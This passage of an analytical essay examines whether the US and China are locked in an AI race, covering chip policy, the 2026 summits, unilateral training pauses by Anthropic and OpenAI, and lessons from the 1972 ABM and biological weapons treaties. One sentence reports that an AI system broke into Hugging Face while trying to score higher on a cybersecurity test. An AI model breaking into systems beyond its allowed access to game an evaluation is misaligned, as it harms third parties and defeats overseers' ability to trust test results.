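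Chinese firms can't buy all the chips they want, so their low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition. Beijing's treatment of the chips they could buy is better evidence. The most advanced chip that the United States lets China buy is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Graylin wrote earlier in the year that the Chinese government required companies to get its approval for such purchases, and that apparently none had gone through. If Beijing wanted AGI as soon as possible, it would probably have let its companies buy the chips. It seems to care more about building its own chip industry, although that industry would also help it in a longer race.

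The two countries also disagree about how China has kept so close. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and Graylin says that most or all labs, including American ones, distil one another's models. Chinese labs are easier to catch because the leading American models run only on their owners' servers, while anyone can download most Chinese models and use them unobserved.

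If Washington's accusation is right, the United States would risk less by slowing or stopping alone, because a China that depended on American models could catch up but would struggle to pull ahead. If Graylin is right, China could continue without American help, so an American pause would be riskier.

### What the governments have said and agreed

Trump's public statements about the danger changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Xi took a more measured tone when he visited Washington later that month. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

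At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical passages from the two announcements. Neither passage mentions a limit on development. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) writes that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is".

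The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC News that they had agreed that at least minimal guardrails for AI would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on its security risks.

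Their most specific agreement was that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition. Ng (2026) reported from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

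All this required very little of either side. An incident channel could keep a false alarm from becoming a crisis, and regular talks could help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger. But neither government had to slow down, so a government in any of the three games could have signed.

Trump's opposition to global rules looks like deadlock, in which a bloc would refuse even a treaty that worked. It could also reflect a belief that China would cheat, or a dislike of international regulation in general. The move from "hoax" to minimal guardrails suggests he now sees more danger in AI, or more political risk in ignoring it. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a higher estimate of the danger makes breaking restraint less attractive but does not reduce the fear of stopping alone.

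Xi's appeals are also hard to interpret, because China is behind and would gain from an American slowdown whether or not it meant to slow down itself. Beijing's guidance to its own developers is somewhat better evidence. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, makes preventing a loss of control one of its guiding principles. Chinese officials therefore treat the danger as real in domestic guidance as well as in diplomacy, although the framework does not require anyone to develop AI more slowly.

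The most revealing test would be for either government to offer mutual limits with inspections and penalties, of the kind researchers have proposed. Neither has publicly done so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### When firms slow down alone

Neither government has tried the one-sided change that Nash's test considers, but two American firms have, on a small scale.

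Their slowdown followed months of public calls for one. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training in July after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that month to help build the tools for slowing development if it ever became necessary. A firm would have less need of such tools if it thought it could safely slow down alone.

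On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But Altman said that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was probably a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

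Anthropic partly met that challenge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones.

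*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" and explaining that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

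Both can be right. Anthropic may fall six weeks behind in the market while the world gains only about one-twentieth of that time, because other firms carry on and Anthropic continues smaller-scale research. In Gan's model, too, the benefit is much smaller when one lab slows down alone than when all do.

Anthropic's delay raises the question of whether racing was ever an equilibrium, because it shows that at least one firm was willing to slow down somewhat without a promise from its rivals. Anthropic may think its own next model would add to the danger, in which case slowing down helps even while others race. It may also expect other benefits. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits, which leads competitors to copy them. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the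 industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

There are also signs that slowing down alone can put a developer at a disadvantage. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the pledges worried some start-ups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to work on safety, and that this had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

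OpenAI's pause can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because the pause came first. OpenAI may have paused in response to Amodei's September essay or because of its own problems. On 30 November it also proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety techniques improved. Musk and Hassabis have endorsed a slower pace, but companies give up much less by endorsing one than by delaying. Rivals also had little time to react to Anthropic's delay, which it revealed only at the end of November.

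The response in China was weaker still. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar moment of doubt. In the headline of *AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026), Sina asked whether the two American companies were slowing down to escape danger or to profit from a monopoly. Sacks had raised much the same suspicion. A signal of restraint works only if the rival believes it, and some people in both countries suspected a commercial motive.

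From Beijing's point of view, the United States had not slowed down. Two firms had paused parts of their work, but their competitors continued and Washington tightened its chip controls. These pauses therefore can't show how China would respond to a bloc that clearly held back.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. On this view, a leader can slow down somewhat without its rival's consent.

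Estimates of the American lead differ widely. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Graylin, writing earlier in 2026, puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. If all American frontier developers paused for six weeks and China did not, the pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead on Amodei's figures, and between about half and two-thirds on Graylin's.

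Using up the whole lead on safety work would also leave the two blocs level. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is when the winner takes the fewest precautions. Taking time for safety work now could therefore make the race more reckless later, unless the two sides had reached an agreement by then.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it, and he supports three bills on chips and export controls. But such controls do not automatically make it easier to slow down. Suppose they raise America's chance of coming first by ten percentage points whatever it does, from 50 to 60 percent if both blocs race and from 30 to 40 percent if it holds back alone. Holding back alone still lowers its chance by 20 points. With a first-mover advantage of 80, that is an expected loss of 16, the same as in the running example.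 The controls make unilateral restraint easier only if they raise America's chance of coming first more when it holds back alone than when both blocs race.

### Whether China is in the same race

Graylin argues that the United States has misunderstood the competition, because no country can win at AI for good. Software advantages don't last, and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. While American companies pursue AGI, Chinese companies are deploying cheaper models on a vast scale. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robot installations.

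Chinese policy offers some support for this. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, is mainly a plan for spreading AI through the economy. Its targets for adoption by people and businesses include more than 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Beijing's reluctance to let firms buy American chips also fits Graylin's account better than it fits an all-out effort to reach AGI first.

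Graylin adds that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than most countries, and that its government reviews models before public release. This suggests that a country can have very capable developers without cutting back on safety work. However, the reviews deal largely with content such as political speech, so they are weaker evidence that developers are taking care not to lose control of advanced AI.

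Several facts point the other way. Chinese models are close behind the frontier, and Alibaba has said it wants to build AGI. Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors that seldom coordinate, but this competition could push them towards AGI even if Beijing had no plan to get there first. Graylin also accepts that the state can direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake. China's current focus on diffusion does not rule out a later race to AGI, because wide use of AI brings in money and experience that would help China compete.

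If Graylin is right that China is not racing, the best American reply depends on the danger, c. With c at 10, racing is still the best reply. With c at 25, the United States is racing because it has misread China, and it gets 9 less than it would by holding back. In that case, better information about Chinese intentions could slow the race without a treaty. But American leaders would need to be at least 64 percent sure of China's restraint, which is hard when Chinese models are only months behind the frontier.

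Graylin's game theory is less convincing than the evidence about China. Graylin objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes a single round without communication, and that in repeated play the best strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. But communication alone does not change a prisoner's dilemma, and although repetition makes restraint possible, no one strategy is best against every opponent. Graylin also describes the United States as hunting a stag, superintelligence, while China hunts hares. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, so the comparison fails if the United States could build superintelligence by itself. If it couldn't, China would have little reason to fear the attempt.

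Graylin's more cautious version is easier to defend. In it, the commercial competition is a repeated stag hunt and the security competition is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could then trade and share safety research in good faith while still distrusting each other's military programmes. The agreements of September and November fit this version, since the two sides set up talks but left their dispute over chips unresolved.

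### Two treaties of 1972

Earlier arms agreements show how rivals behaved after making promises. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties that had very different results.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country two sites at first and one from 1974, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each site. A nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build, and satellites could photograph them. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

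Cheating also offered little, because the other side could overwhelm new defences by adding missiles, usually for less money than the defences had cost, and could do so before the breach mattered. The treaty did not end the arms race, though. Both sides kept adding nuclear warheads, which it did not limit.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a Soviet promise. The United States lost little by stopping alone because it could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated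 meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

A germ weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, so the Soviet Union could expect to cheat for years without a response. Distrust may also have mattered, since some scientists who worked in the programme later said they had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. The United States was in fact holding back, but the Soviet Union had no reliable way to confirm it.

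Satellites can find a large AI data centre much as they found the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the work inside may be as hard to identify as the work in a germ laboratory, because the same chips can run permitted services or a forbidden training run. The payoffs also favour restraint less than they did for missile defence, because a superpower could answer a new radar with more missiles, but nobody knows whether a bloc could answer a rival's lead in AI in time. Anthropic's delay resembles Nixon's decision of 1969 in that a party can stop alone if it loses little by doing so, but its rival will follow only if it can see the restraint and would rather match it than exploit it.
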